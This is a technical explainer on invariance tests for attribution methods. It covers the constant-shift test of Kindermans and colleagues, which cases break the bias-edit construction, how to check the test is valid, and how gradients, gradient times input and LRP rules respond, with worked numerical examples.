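# Invariance tests for attribution methods

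## What attribution methods compute, and why identical models can test them

An attribution method scores how much each part of an input contributed to one output of a machine-learning model. The standard example uses an image classifier, a neural network that turns pixel values into a score for each class. The attribution method takes the network, one picture and one class, and returns a number for each pixel. Displayed as a picture, those numbers form a saliency map. Attribution also works for words in a sentence or atoms in a molecule. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, applied attribution to a network that grades diabetic eye disease from photographs of the retina, where a specialist may well want to know which spots produced the grade.

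Checking attribution scores is harder than producing them because the true scores are usually unknown. Invariance tests are one way to check a method without knowing the true scores. The tester builds two models that provably compute the same thing, runs the attribution method on both, and checks whether the scores differ.

The network is a function F that turns a list of features x = (x₁, …, xₙ) into one number. For a classifier, this number is usually a logit, the class score before softmax turns the scores into probabilities. An attribution is a second list (a₁, …, aₙ), where aᵢ is the contribution of xᵢ to F(x). If F is linear, F(x) = w₁x₁ + … + wₙxₙ, the natural choice is aᵢ = wᵢxᵢ. This is the amount by which the output would change if feature i went to zero, so it depends on a comparison with zero, and the choice of zero needs a justification. Sundararajan and colleagues point out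 that when people blame an outcome on a cause, they compare it with what would have happened without the cause. They make this comparison explicit with a baseline, a reference input that represents the absence of anything to detect. For images, they use an all-black picture.

A deep network has no single weight wᵢ for each feature, so attribution methods use different quantities in its place.

### What each method reads

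*Learning how to explain neural networks* (Kindermans, Schütt and colleagues, 2017) sorts attribution methods by purpose. Some describe the function the network computes, some describe the pattern in the data that it detects, and some describe how much each input contributes to the output. For invariance tests it is more useful to sort the methods by what they use to compute a score, because a score can change only if something used to compute it changes.

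The gradient, ∂F/∂xᵢ, depends only on the function. It measures how much the output changes when feature i changes by a tiny amount. Its weakness is that it is local. Sundararajan and colleagues give the example F(x) = 1 − max(0, 1 − x), which rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1 and is flat afterwards. At x = 2 the gradient is zero, although x is the only feature and setting it to 0 would lower the output from 1 to 0.

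Gradients of real networks also fluctuate under small changes to the input. In *SmoothGrad*, Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017) moved between two images that look the same to a human and saw the partial derivatives for a single pixel change significantly along the way. Their remedy, SmoothGrad, adds random Gaussian noise to the input n times, computes a map for each noisy copy, and averages the maps. They saw little further change beyond about 50 copies. SmoothGrad can also wrap another attribution method, and it then uses the same information as that method.

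Gradient times input, xᵢ · ∂F/∂xᵢ, multiplies the gradient by the feature's value, following the linear case. That value depends on how the data is encoded. Smilkov and colleagues note that if black is encoded as 0, the map will never highlight a black ball on a white background, even when the classifier correctly recognises the ball. Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje (2017), in *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences*, describe the method as having an implicit baseline of all zeros, which seems right.

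Integrated gradients, the method that Sundararajan and colleagues propose, lets the user choose the baseline x′. It walks in a straight line from x′ to x, averages the gradient along the way, and multiplies by the distance travelled:

aᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂F(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα

In practice, a sum over 20 to 300 steps replaces the integral. The scores satisfy completeness, which means they add up to F(x) − F(x′), the model's output at the input minus its output at the baseline. In the flat example above, with baseline 0, the single feature gets a score of 1 instead of 0.

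Shapley values come from cooperative game theory, where they divide a joint payoff among players. Here the players are features. Start at the baseline, switch the features to their actual values one at a time, record how much the output changes at each switch, and average over every possible order. Written over sets S of features that do not include i, with d features in all,

aᵢ = Σ_S [|S|! (d − |S| − 1)! / d!] × [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)]

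where v(S) is the output when the features in S have their actual values and the others sit at the baseline. (Other versions of v average over data, as Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, explain in their survey of the field.) The exact sum is hopeless for a large image, so software approximates it.

Shapley values are also complete, but they can disagree with integrated gradients. For F = min(x₁, x₂), with baseline (0, 0) and input (1, 3), integrated gradients attributes the whole output of 1 to x₁, because x₁ is the smaller value all along the line from baseline to input. Shapley values give ½ to each feature, because changing either one alone leaves the output at 0. Sundararajan and colleagues, who proposed integrated gradients, call a preference between these two answers somewhat subjective.

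Completeness fixes the sum of the scores but not how that sum is divided among the inputs. Montavon, Bach and colleagues (2015), in *Explaining NonLinear Classification Decisions with Deep Taylor Decomposition*, illustrate this with two absurd methods, one that spreads the output evenly over all pixels and one that assigns it all to the first pixel. For a function whose output is never negative, both methods meet the formal requirements that the scores add up to the output and are never negative.

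The methods described so far need only a model's outputs and gradients, while the remaining methods use its internal layers.

*Striving for Simplicity* (2014) introduced Guided Backprop, which modifies the gradient. Backpropagation computes the gradient layer by layer, from the output back to the input. Many of a network's units are ReLUs, which pass on positive numbers and turn negative ones into zero. Ordinary backpropagation stops the gradient at any ReLU that output zero during the forward pass. Guided Backprop also discards any negative signal that reaches a ReLU.

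*Grad-CAM* (2016) highlights regions of an image rather than single pixels, using the coarse feature maps Aᵏ from the last convolutional layer of an image network. It weights each map by αₖ, the gradient of the class score with respect to that map, averaged over all positions. It then displays ReLU(Σₖ αₖAᵏ).

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) treats the output as a quantity to hand back through the network without loss. Bach, Binder and colleagues (2015), in *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*, start with the output itself as the "relevance" of the last neuron. A neuron k with relevance Rₖ then passes to each neuron i that feeds it the share

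Rₖ × aᵢwᵢₖ / Σₕ aₕwₕₖ

where aᵢ is now the activation of neuron i and wᵢₖ the weight between the two. They define LRP by the constraint that relevance survives from layer to layer, and many sharing rules meet it.

Montavon and colleagues developed deep Taylor decomposition to better justify such rules. It gives each neuron its own baseline, the root point x̃, at which there is no relevance to share. The share of input i is then proportional to wᵢ(xᵢ − x̃ᵢ). Setting x̃ to zero gives the LRP rule above, so *The (Un)reliability of Saliency Methods* (Kindermans, Hooker and colleagues, 2017) treats LRP as a case of deep Taylor decomposition.

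DeepLIFT (Shrikumar and colleagues) runs the input and a baseline through the network and measures how much each neuron's activation differs between the two runs. For a unit that turns x into y, its Rescale rule replaces the derivative with the ratio Δy/Δx. Chaining these ratios with the ordinary weights from output to input gives scores that add up to the total difference in output. Their example is a single ReLU with a bias of −10. For an input of 10 + ε, with ε small and positive, the output is ε. Gradient times input assigns the feature a score of 10 + ε, while DeepLIFT with a baseline of 0 assigns it ε.

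PatternNet and PatternAttribution are motivated by the observation that a model's weights are a poor guide to where the signal is. Kindermans, Schütt and colleagues illustrate this with two-feature data in which the quantity of interest, y, appears only in the first feature, while a nuisance term appears equally in both. The linear model that recovers y has weights (1, −1). The second feature contains nothing of y, but its weight is large because it is needed to cancel the nuisance term. Both methods instead learn a direction a for each neuron, called the pattern, from the covariance between the neuron's inputs and its output over the training data. For a linear neuron, a = cov[x, y]/var(y), and neurons with a ReLU get an adjusted version.

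PatternNet is the gradient computation with patterns in place of weights. PatternAttribution uses the element-by-element product of weight and pattern. In deep Taylor terms, PatternAttribution picks the root point x̃ = x − a(w·x), and when this is substituted into the sharing rule, the value of x cancels out of the shares.

| Method | Uses the input value directly | Baseline | Uses internal layers |
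|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | no | none | no |
| SmoothGrad | as the wrapped method | as the wrapped method | as the wrapped method |
| Gradient times input | yes | zero, implicitly | no |
| Integrated gradients | yes, relative to the baseline | the user's choice | no |
| Shapley values | yes, relative to the baseline | the user's choice | no |
| Guided Backprop | no | none | yes |
| Grad-CAM | no, but uses feature-map activations | none | yes |
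| LRP | yes | zero root point | yes |
| DeepLIFT | yes, relative to the baseline | the user's choice | yes |
| PatternNet | no | none | yes, plus training data |
| PatternAttribution | no | root point learned from training data | yes, plus training data |

### Why the scores are hard to check

A saliency map for a picture of a gazelle may be a scatter of bright dots, many of them on the grass. Smilkov and colleagues offer two possible explanations for this kind of map. The scattered pixels may really be central to the network's decision, though that would be surprising, or the gradient may be a bad measure of importance. The map alone cannot show which explanation is right. A table of true contributions would, but as Kindermans, Hooker and colleagues observe, anyone who could write that table would already understand how the network reaches its decisions and would not need the method.

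The obvious experiments have the same problem. One is to scramble the highest-scoring pixels and see whether the class score drops. It may drop because those pixels mattered, or because the network was not trained on pictures with scrambled patches. Another is to draw a box around the object and measure how much of the attribution falls inside. This assumes that the network relies on the object, but Sundararajan and colleagues show a butterfly picture in which some of the attribution falls on the leaf, quite possibly because the leaf helps the network classify the picture. They report that they could not think of an experiment that separates the effects of altered data, a faulty model and a faulty attribution method.

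One partial exception is a protocol for text classifiers described by Sarpong and Commey, in which researchers plant a known shortcut in the training data, verify that the model relies on it, and check whether the attribution method ranks the shortcut words near the top. This provides real ground truth, but only for the planted words in a model trained for the purpose. Comparing the results with those of a second attribution method doesn't help much either. The same survey cites a comparison of six methods on four tasks in which the median rank correlation between explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5, and it argues that such disagreement often reflects different baselines or different notions of a missing feature. Disagreement between two methods therefore doesn't necessarily mean that either is wrong.

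### Holding the function fixed

A tester can compare a method with itself by applying it to two models that give the same outputs and differ only in something that ought not to matter. If the first model relies on the grass, so does the second. The test scrambles no pixels, so unnatural pictures can't explain a difference between the two maps. Any difference must come from the method, through one of the other ingredients it uses. The tester can learn this without knowing the true scores, but can't tell from the test which map is better.

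Invariance tests assume that certain differences should not change an attribution. Sundararajan and colleagues state one version of this premise as an axiom called implementation invariance, which requires that functionally equivalent networks always receive identical attributions. Two networks are functionally equivalent if their outputs are equal for all inputs, however different the networks are inside. They reason that attribution means dividing the credit for an output among the inputs, and this definition doesn't refer to a network's internal structure. They also note that a network with more parameters than it needs can represent one function in several ways. The random starting point of training may decide which one it ends up with, and it would be strange for the explanation of a diagnosis to depend on that.

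The premise is open to dispute. Montavon and colleagues deliberately use the network's layers because, they argue, training breaks the problem into simpler pieces that make relevance easier to trace. Someone who wants to know how a network arrives at its answer might accept different maps for two networks that reach the same answer differently. But then the scores partly describe the network's internal structure, and presenting them simply as each pixel's contribution to the output is misleading.

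Gradients satisfy implementation invariance automatically, since the derivative of a function is the same however one computes it. Integrated gradients and Shapley values inherit the property, because they use only gradients or outputs. Methods that pass finite differences or shares from layer to layer have no such guarantee, and Sundararajan and colleagues give a pair of equivalent networks on which DeepLIFT and LRP each produce two different answers. They trace the problem to the chain rule, which does not hold for finite differences in general. (Along a single chain of units the ratios do cancel. Trouble needs several features sharing the credit, because with only one feature completeness already settles the score.)

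Kindermans, Hooker and colleagues propose a second requirement, input invariance, which requires an attribution method to mirror the model's sensitivity to transformations of the input. A transformation that does not affect the model should therefore not affect the attribution scores. In their example, they add the same vector to every input of a handwritten-digit classifier and build a second network that cancels this constant shift.

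Implementation invariance and input invariance cover different pairs of models. For example, one model might predict electricity demand from the temperature in degrees Celsius, while a copy takes the temperature in kelvin and first subtracts 273.15. The two make the same prediction for any given day, but they are different functions, because an input of 20 represents 20 °C in the first model and −253.15 °C in the second. Implementation invariance compares models that agree when they receive the same numbers, so it places no constraint on this pair. Input invariance does constrain the pair, because it compares each input with its transformed counterpart. A method can therefore satisfy implementation invariance and still violate input invariance.

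The pairs also test different columns of the table. Rewriting a network while keeping its function changes the internal layers but not the input or the baseline. The constant shift constructed by Kindermans, Hooker and colleagues keeps every weight but changes the numbers that encode the input. It is unclear from the phrase "mirror the sensitivity of the model" whether the baseline should shift too. Under a stricter requirement, affine scale invariance, the model, input and baseline change together.

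## Building the constant-shift test and checking that it is valid

The constant-shift test needs a trained network f₁ and a vector m with one entry per input feature. The tester adds m to every input x, then edits the network so that the shift cancels out. Kindermans and colleagues make this edit in the first layer. Before applying its ReLU, a neuron there computes z = w·x + b₁, where w holds its weights and b₁ is its bias. On the shifted input it would compute w·x + w·m + b₁. The extra term w·m is the same for every input, because w and m are both fixed, so the tester can subtract it from the bias once and for all:

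b₂ = b₁ − w·m

Each first-layer neuron has its own weights and so gets its own correction. All the weights stay as they were, and so do the biases in later layers. Call the edited network f₂. On the shifted input, each of its first-layer neurons computes

w·(x + m) + b₂ = w·x + w·m + b₁ − w·m = w·x + b₁

which is exactly what the same neuron in f₁ computes on the original input. The later layers receive only these first-layer activations, and the two networks have identical later layers, so the outputs are equal too: f₂(x + m) = f₁(x). Nothing in the algebra requires x to come from the dataset, so this holds for every possible x. Differentiating both sides with respect to x then shows that the gradient of f₂ at x + m equals the gradient of f₁ at x.

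A network with a single neuron illustrates this. Take f₁(x) = ReLU(2x₁ − x₂ + 1), the input (1, 0.5) and the shift m = (−1, −1). The weights are w = (2, −1), so w·m = −2 + 1 = −1 and the new bias is 1 − (−1) = 2. The shifted input is (0, −0.5).

| | Original network | Shifted network |
|---|---|---|
| Function | ReLU(2x₁ − x₂ + 1) | ReLU(2x₁ − x₂ + 2) |
| Input | (1, 0.5) | (0, −0.5) |
| Output | 2 − 0.5 + 1 = 2.5 | 0 + 0.5 + 2 = 2.5 |
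| Gradient | (2, −1) | (2, −1) |

The sign of the correction is easy to get wrong. Kindermans and colleagues write that they add the shift to the bias, though their formula correctly subtracts w·m. Adding w·m would give a bias of 0 and an output of 0.5, and leaving the bias unchanged would give an output of 1.5. The two networks agree only when the second receives the shifted version of the first's input. If both receive (1, 0.5), the first returns 2.5 and the second 3.5.

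In their main experiment, Kindermans and colleagues trained one network on MNIST, a standard set of small images of handwritten digits, for 10 epochs (passes through the training data). The network had three layers of 1,024 ReLU neurons and took pixel values between 0 and 1. They then shifted every pixel by −1, so that the values ran from −1 to 0, and computed the second network from the first without retraining. Both networks had an accuracy of 98.3%. The two accuracies must match if the algebra is right.

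Training a second network on the shifted images might well have produced the same accuracy, but it would have made the test invalid. Two networks can each classify 98.3% of digits correctly while misclassifying different digits and relying on different strokes. Their saliency maps could then differ because the networks differ, so a mismatch would not show a fault in the attribution method.

### Editing the bias or wrapping the model

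The tester can also build the pair by adding a step before the original network that subtracts m from the input, so that f₂(u) = f₁(u − m) for any input u. This wrapped model computes the same function as the bias-edited one, but it is easier to build because the tester doesn't need to know anything about the first layer, or even whether the model has one in the usual sense. The choice makes no difference for methods that use only outputs and gradients, because the subtraction has a derivative of 1 and so leaves the gradient unchanged.

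The wrapper adds a layer, which can be a problem for methods that propagate scores backward layer by layer. In *Optimizing Explanations by Network Canonization and Hyperparameter Search*, Pahde, Yolcu and colleagues (2022) give chains of linear operations as one reason such methods can produce different scores for the same function. The wrapper's subtraction followed by an ordinary first layer forms such a chain.

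LRP's result can depend on whether the test uses a subtraction layer or a bias edit. In the subtraction layer, each neuron has a single input, a weight of 1, and a bias of −m for that feature. Under the basic LRP rule, a lone input receives all of its neuron's relevance, so the wrapped model's map is identical to the original and LRP passes. The bias edit adds no such layer, so LRP computes relevance shares from the shifted pixel values, and the map changes.

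Some versions of LRP also count the bias when they compute the shares. With these versions, the wrapper gives yet another answer, because the share becomes the shifted value divided by the original value. In the example above, the shares are 0/1 = 0 for the first feature and −0.5/0.5 = −1 for the second, so the first feature loses all its relevance and the second feature's relevance changes sign.

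Users of LRP often assign different rules to different layers, and Pahde and colleagues use a special rule for only the first convolutional layer in one configuration. If a tester writes the subtraction as a convolution, LRP applies that rule to the subtraction instead of the intended layer.

For layer-by-layer methods, the bias edit is the cleaner test because it doesn't change the architecture. The wrapper is still a useful reference because its outputs are correct by design. If the bias-edited network's outputs differ from the wrapper's, the edited network contains a mistake.

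### What breaks the equality

The proof assumes that the first layer receives exactly x + m, that every weight in a neuron multiplies a shifted value, and that the layer has a bias to edit. All three assumptions hold in the MNIST network above, where each first-layer neuron is connected to every pixel, but at least one usually fails in a typical image network.

**Zero padding** is the most awkward case. A convolutional layer slides a small filter across the image, and at the edges part of the filter would extend past the image, so many networks surround the image with a border of zeros. The layer adds this border after the tester shifts the image, so the border stays at zero. MNIST digits, for example, are white on black. In the original encoding black is 0, so the border blends into the background. After a shift of −1, black is −1 and white is 0, so every digit sits in a white frame that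 the original network never saw.

Pahde and colleagues work through an example of a related problem, merging a normalization layer into the convolution after it. The input is 3 × 3 with a border of zeros one pixel wide, and the filter is 2 × 2 with every weight equal to 1. Adding 1 to every input value raises each of the 16 outputs by the number of weights that overlap the input rather than the border, which is 4 in the middle, 2 at the edges and 1 in the corners. But a convolution adds the same bias for a filter at every position, so the formula b₁ − w·m subtracts 4 everywhere, including at the edges and corners.

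| Place in the output | Number of outputs | Rise from the shift | Error after the bias edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Middle | 4 | 4 | none |
| Edges | 8 | 2 | too low by 2 |
| Corners | 4 | 1 | too low by 3 |

An exact correction would need a whole map of biases, which an ordinary convolutional layer can't hold.

On a large image, few positions are affected. For a 3 × 3 filter on a 224 × 224 image with a one-pixel border, they make up under 2% of the layer's outputs. Ignoring them is still risky, because later layers combine neighbouring positions and so spread the error inwards, and because some networks use information about the border. *Padding Aware Neurons* (Garcia Gasulla, 2023) describes filters in trained image networks that learn to detect the padding and pass on the border's location.

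Padding with the value m instead of 0 fixes the problem, because the border then shifts too. The wrapper avoids the problem because it subtracts m before the network adds its zeros. *On the Interplay of Convolutional Padding and Adversarial Robustness* (Gavrikov, 2023) lists three alternatives to zeros: mirroring the image at the edge, repeating the last pixel, and wrapping around to the opposite side. All three are harmless if the shift is uniform, because they fill the border with copies of input values that have already been shifted.

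A shift that varies from pixel to pixel is a problem for convolutions even without padding. Kindermans and colleagues also used shifts in the form of a checkerboard and a hand-drawn cat. These work in their fully connected network because each neuron has one fixed weight per pixel, so w·m is a single number. A convolutional filter covers a different part of the cat at each position, so w·m changes as the filter moves, and again one bias isn't enough to cancel it.

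A first layer without a bias is easier to deal with, because the tester can add one. Designers often leave the bias out when a normalization layer follows, since that layer has its own offset. In a PyTorch forum thread, *How to add bias=True in lienar layer*, a user copies the model, creates a new layer with a bias, and clones the old weights into it. The new bias must be set to zero before the tester subtracts w·m, because PyTorch normally fills new biases with small random numbers, which would change the function.

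**Normalization before the first layer** rescales the shift. Image pipelines commonly subtract a fixed mean from each colour channel and divide by a fixed standard deviation s. A shift of m in the raw pixels then reaches the first layer as m/s, so the correction has to be w·(m/s). With s = 0.229, a common value for the red channel, a shift of −1 becomes about −4.4. The simplest solution is to add the shift after normalization, directly to the first layer's input.

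Preprocessing that depends on the image is riskier. If the pipeline subtracts each image's own average, a uniform shift disappears before it reaches the network, so editing the bias to compensate introduces an error. Conditional steps are even riskier. SHAP is a software package for computing Shapley values, and the preprocessing function in SHAP's *Explain an Intermediate Layer of VGG16 on ImageNet (PyTorch)* divides an image by 255 only if its largest value exceeds 1. Suppose the brightest pixel is 0.9 and the tester adds 0.5. The maximum is now 1.4, so the function divides by 255 as if the image were on the 0–255 scale, and the network receives an almost solid black image.

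Clipping the shifted input destroys information that no bias can restore. If a pipeline forces pixel values into the range from 0 to 1, a shift of −1 turns every MNIST digit into all zeros. In the two-feature example, clipping would turn (0, −0.5) into (0, 0), and the output would be 2 instead of 2.5. The shift itself can be clipped, because the proof holds for any shift vector as long as the bias correction uses the same one. Kindermans and colleagues limited the entries of their cat-shaped shift to between −0.3 and 0.3 so that the digit stayed visible.

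### The forward check

Mistakes are easy to make in building the test, so the tester should compare the two models' outputs before comparing any attributions. In this forward check, the tester runs f₁ on a batch of inputs and f₂ on the shifted versions of those inputs, then records the largest difference between the outputs.

The validity check should compare logits. Matching predicted classes are weak evidence, since a model can be quite wrong at the border of an image and still classify the dog in the middle correctly. Softmax probabilities are not much better, because a top probability near 1 can stay there even if the logits change considerably.

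Some of the inputs should come from outside the dataset. Integrated gradients evaluates the model along a path from the baseline, and SmoothGrad evaluates it on noisy copies, so checking agreement only on clean photographs misses some of the inputs those methods use. If the construction is right, the equality holds for every input, so random noise is a good test case. Both models must also be in evaluation mode, since otherwise layers such as dropout, which randomly switches off neurons during training, will make even a single model give different outputs for the same input.

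The difference will rarely be exactly zero, because computers round. In another PyTorch forum thread, *Manually adding biases to convolution gives wrong results*, users compared a convolution with a built-in bias to one where they added the same bias separately. The largest difference was about 8 × 10⁻⁷ in 32-bit arithmetic and zero in 64-bit arithmetic. A deep network can amplify such errors, so no threshold suits every network. Repeating the check in 64-bit arithmetic is more informative than picking a threshold, because rounding errors should shrink by several orders of magnitude, while an error caused by incorrect padding or bias will stay the same size.

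Large shifts increase rounding error. Neighbouring 32-bit floating-point numbers near 10,000 are about 0.001 apart, so adding 10,000 to a pixel value between 0 and 1 and then subtracting it loses most of the decimal places. A shift of about the same size as the data avoids this.

The plain gradient provides an easy second check. It must be the same for both models, so if the gradient maps differ, the tester should look for a mistake in the pair before faulting any attribution method. The one exception is when a neuron's value before its ReLU is almost exactly zero. Rounding can then push the value across zero, which changes the gradient abruptly although the output barely moves. This should affect isolated inputs, not the whole batch.

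### Comparing the two maps

Kindermans and colleagues compared their heatmaps by eye. That is enough when a cat appears on top of a digit, but subtler changes need a numerical measure, and different measures detect different changes. Suppose a method gives four features the scores (4, 3, 2, 1) in the original model. The table shows how four common measures respond to some possible scores for the shifted model.

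| Scores in the shifted model | Largest difference | Cosine similarity | Rank correlation | Top-2 overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (8, 6, 4, 2): all doubled | 4 | 1 | 1 | 2 of 2 |
| (14, 13, 12, 11): 10 added to each | 10 | 0.95 | 1 | 2 of 2 |
| (4, 3, 1, 2): lowest two swapped | 1 | 0.97 | 0.8 | 2 of 2 |
| (−4, −3, −2, −1): all signs reversed | 8 | −1 | −1 | 0 of 2 |

Cosine similarity compares the directions of the two lists of scores and ignores their overall size. Rank correlation depends only on the order of the features. Top-k overlap counts how many of the k highest-scoring features the two maps share and ignores everything below them. The largest difference is the only measure that detects all four changes.

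A method passes the test only if the attributions are identical, so the largest difference is the natural measure for deciding between a pass and a failure. This difference depends on the units of the scores. If all the scores are smaller than 10⁻⁸, any two maps will pass at a tolerance of 10⁻⁶. Dividing the difference by the largest absolute score in the original map removes this dependence. The other measures then help to describe a failure. For example, a user who only wants to know which ten words mattered most may not care that all the scores doubled. Rank correlation needs care with images, because thousands of background pixels can have scores near zero, and rounding alone may decide their order.

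Processing the maps before comparing them can hide a failure completely. If the tester divides each map by its own maximum, the doubled scores in the first row become identical to the originals. Rescaling each map to run from 0 to 1 also removes the added 10 in the second row, and plotting software often does this automatically when it chooses a colour scale. Two heatmaps can therefore look the same even though every number in them is different.

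Taking absolute values hides the sign reversal in the last row. This is a risk with a shift of −1, which changes a mid-grey pixel from 0.5 to −0.5. In the two-feature example, gradient times input changes the second feature's score from −0.5 to 0.5, but both scores have an absolute value of 0.5. Summing the colour channels can also hide changes if those in red and blue cancel. It is safest to compare the raw scores and process them only for display.

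Methods that use random numbers need the same random numbers in both runs. In *Feature visualization not repeateable using torchcam for a CNN classifier*, a third PyTorch forum thread, a user got different maps from the same model on each run. The cause was the random noise that the method adds to its input, and the suggested solution was to fix the random seed. For the constant-shift test, this means adding the same noise to x and to x + m, because otherwise SmoothGrad will seem to fail even on a perfect pair.

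### The Input Invariance metric in Quantus

Quantus, a Python toolkit for evaluating explanation methods, includes a ready-made version of the test called Input Invariance. Version 0.3.3 added this metric, according to the release notes in Ecosyste.ms' *Recent Releases of quantus*. The metric accepts PyTorch and TensorFlow models and works on images, tables and time series. By default it shifts every input value by −1, the same shift that Kindermans and colleagues used for their main MNIST experiment. Users can choose another number, but it has to be the same for all features, so the shift can't be a pattern such as a checkerboard or an image of a cat.

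Quantus edits the model with a function called add_mean_shift_to_first_layer, which takes the shift and the input shape as arguments. Its documentation gives the formula derived above, b₂ = b₁ − w·m. Neither the documentation nor the arguments provide for a different padding value or a map of biases, so anyone with a zero-padded first layer should run the forward check separately. The function returns the edited model, so this check is easy to run.

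For each input, the metric returns True if the attributions stayed the same and False if they changed. It has no setting for a tolerance or a similarity measure, so a False may mean that the attribution map is unrecognisable or that a few pixels differ by slightly more than the software allows. According to the package's PyPI page, the metrics' creators have not verified these implementations.

The metric correctly leaves normalization and absolute values off by default, but these defaults don't undo either step if the user's attribution function has already applied it. The example code in the metric's documentation, for instance, takes absolute gradients and sums them over the colour channels before passing them on.

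Quantus' *Tutorial ImageNet Example All Metrics.ipynb* runs the metric on ResNet-18 with gradient maps as the attributions. The metric returns True for 19 of the 20 images and False for the other. Gradients should pass on all 20, so the failure probably comes from the pair of models or from rounding, not from the attribution method. The bias edit is difficult on ResNet-18 because the first layer is a convolution with no bias and a border of zeros three pixels wide, which affects about 5% of the layer's output positions on a 224 × 224 image. But rounding that switched a ReLU on or off could also explain the failure. The notebook doesn't print the two models' outputs side by side, and without them the 19 passes are hard to interpret too.

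## What a constant shift does to each method

On a valid pair, the bias edit leaves every weight, every neuron's activation and the gradient unchanged. Only the pixel values and the first-layer biases differ. A method's scores can therefore change only if it uses one of those two, either directly or through statistics of the training data. For most methods, a few lines of algebra are enough to predict the test result.

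Kindermans and colleagues presented their experiments in 2017 at a workshop of the machine-learning conference NIPS. They acknowledge that the 98.3% accuracy of their two MNIST networks is below the state of the art, but they don't think the gap matters much. It shouldn't, because the algebra holds for a network of any accuracy.

The paper describes the network as convolutional in one sentence and as a multi-layer perceptron (a stack of fully connected layers) in the next. The second description is more believable, because a convolutional layer with one bias per filter couldn't have cancelled the patterned shifts in the paper's later experiments.

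The heatmaps were compared by eye, so the comparison can show that a heatmap changed but not by how much, and "identical" means that nobody could see a difference. The algebra is stronger evidence than the heatmaps for most of the results below.

### Methods that ignore the input's value

The plain gradient always passes the test on a valid pair. In the two-feature example from the previous section, it is (2, −1) in both networks.

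Guided Backprop also passes. Sixt, Granz and Landgraf (2019), in *When Explanations Lie*, compare many backward rules and write one step of this one as

r_l = W_lᵀ [M_l r_{l+1}]⁺

Here r is the signal travelling backward, W_l holds the layer's weights, M_l records which ReLUs were on during the forward pass, and [ ]⁺ sets negative numbers to zero. The input x appears only through M_l. Both networks have the same weights and the same activations that determine M_l, so each backward step gives the same result. PatternNet follows the gradient computation but replaces the weights with patterns, and it also passes if both networks use the same patterns.

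Grad-CAM wasn't in the experiment, but it should pass for a similar reason. It uses the feature maps of the last convolutional layer and the gradients with respect to them, and a valid bias edit changes neither.

Kindermans and colleagues say the three methods they tested pass because they depend only on weights or patterns. They add that the methods would give different maps for two networks with different weights, even if the networks made the same prediction for every input. That can happen with Guided Backprop, but not with the plain gradient, which satisfies implementation invariance.

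The gradient passes the test, but it can also pass when the tester has made a small mistake in the bias correction, so the forward check has to come first. Srinivas and Fleuret (2019), in *Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization*, consider the small network f(x) = w₁ · ReLU(w₀x + b₀) + b₁. Its gradient doesn't change with b₁, and it doesn't change with b₀ unless the change is large enough to switch the ReLU on or off.

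### Multiplying by the input

Gradient times input fails. The shifted network has the same gradient but a different input, so its scores are

(x + m) ⊙ ∇f = x ⊙ ∇f + m ⊙ ∇f

where ⊙ multiplies two vectors element by element. The last term is the whole change. In the two-feature example, the original scores are (1 × 2, 0.5 × −1) = (2, −0.5), and the shifted scores are (0 × 2, −0.5 × −1) = (0, 0.5). The feature that had most of the credit now has none, and the other one has changed sign.

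On MNIST, a shift of −1 subtracts the gradient map from the original scores. In the [0, 1] encoding, the background is 0, so only the strokes of the digit can receive a score. In the [−1, 0] encoding, fully white strokes are 0 and receive no score, while each background pixel is −1 and receives the negative of its gradient. The two maps can overlap only at the grey edges of the strokes, even though they explain the same prediction made by the same computation.

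Sarpong and Commey connect gradient times input to a Taylor expansion around the origin. More exactly, the method uses the slope at x to estimate how much the output would fall if the input moved to the origin. The shift changes the image at the origin from black to white.

It helps to ask where the missing credit went. Srinivas and Fleuret prove that the output of a ReLU network splits exactly into two parts: the sum of the gradient-times-input scores, and the sum of every bias multiplied by the gradient with respect to that bias. In the example the bias has a gradient of 1, so the sums are

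- original network: 2.5 = (2 − 0.5) + 1
- shifted network: 2.5 = (0 + 0.5) + 2

The shift moved one unit from the features to the bias. Gradient times input includes only the features' part, so a change in where the network's constants are stored looks like a change in what the pixels contributed.

Srinivas and Fleuret propose showing both parts. Their saliency map, FullGrad, adds maps of the bias contributions to the gradient-times-input map. FullGrad accounts for the whole output, but it still fails under a constant shift because the shift changes both parts. They evaluated it by removing pixels and by retraining networks on altered images, not by shifting inputs, so this failure is predicted from the formula.

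Ordinary images show the same dependence on zero. In *Input Bias in Rectified Gradients and Modified Saliency Maps*, Brocki (2020) studied Rectified Gradients, a relative of Guided Backprop that keeps only the largest backward signals and multiplies by the input. Its maps leave dark areas blank even when those areas matter for the class. Rescaling the pixels only changes which colour is left blank. Brocki removed the bias by dropping the multiplication by the input.

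### LRP depends on its first-layer rule

Kindermans and colleagues found that LRP fails too. The relevance that reaches the first layer is the same in both networks, because it depends only on weights and activations further up. The attributions differ because of the last step, when LRP divides each first-layer neuron's relevance among the pixels.

With the zero root point, pixel i gets a share proportional to wᵢxᵢ. In *Learning how to explain neural networks*, Kindermans, Schütt and colleagues treat a bias as an extra neuron with a constant value, and in ReLU networks this version of LRP reduces to gradient times input. Its failure is then the same failure as before. But LRP is a family of rules, and Sixt and colleagues list several others. Here is what four of them give for the two-feature example, where the neuron has a relevance of 2.5 to hand out:

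| First-layer rule | Share of input i | Original scores | Shifted scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero root point, bias takes a share | wᵢxᵢ / (w·x + b) | (2, −0.5) | (0, 0.5) |
| Zero root point, bias left out | wᵢxᵢ / w·x | (3.33, −0.83) | (0, 2.5) |
| Positive products only, bias left out | max(0, wᵢxᵢ) / Σₕ max(0, wₕxₕ) | (2.5, 0) | (0, 2.5) |
| Squared weights | wᵢ² / Σₕ wₕ² | (2, 0.5) | (2, 0.5) |

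The shift changes the positive-products rule's result the most, moving all the relevance from one feature to the other. The squared-weights rule, which deep Taylor decomposition offers for inputs that can have either sign, passes because x doesn't appear in it. Whether LRP passes the test therefore depends on the rule used for the first layer. It fails with the zero root point that Kindermans and colleagues tested, but a different rule may give a different result.

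The squared-weights rule passes the test, but Kindermans, Schütt and colleagues point out that it gives the wrong answer on their two-feature data, where the second feature contains only a nuisance term. The weights there are (1, −1), so the rule assigns half of the output to each feature, even though the second contains no information about the output.

### Integrated gradients and the moving baseline

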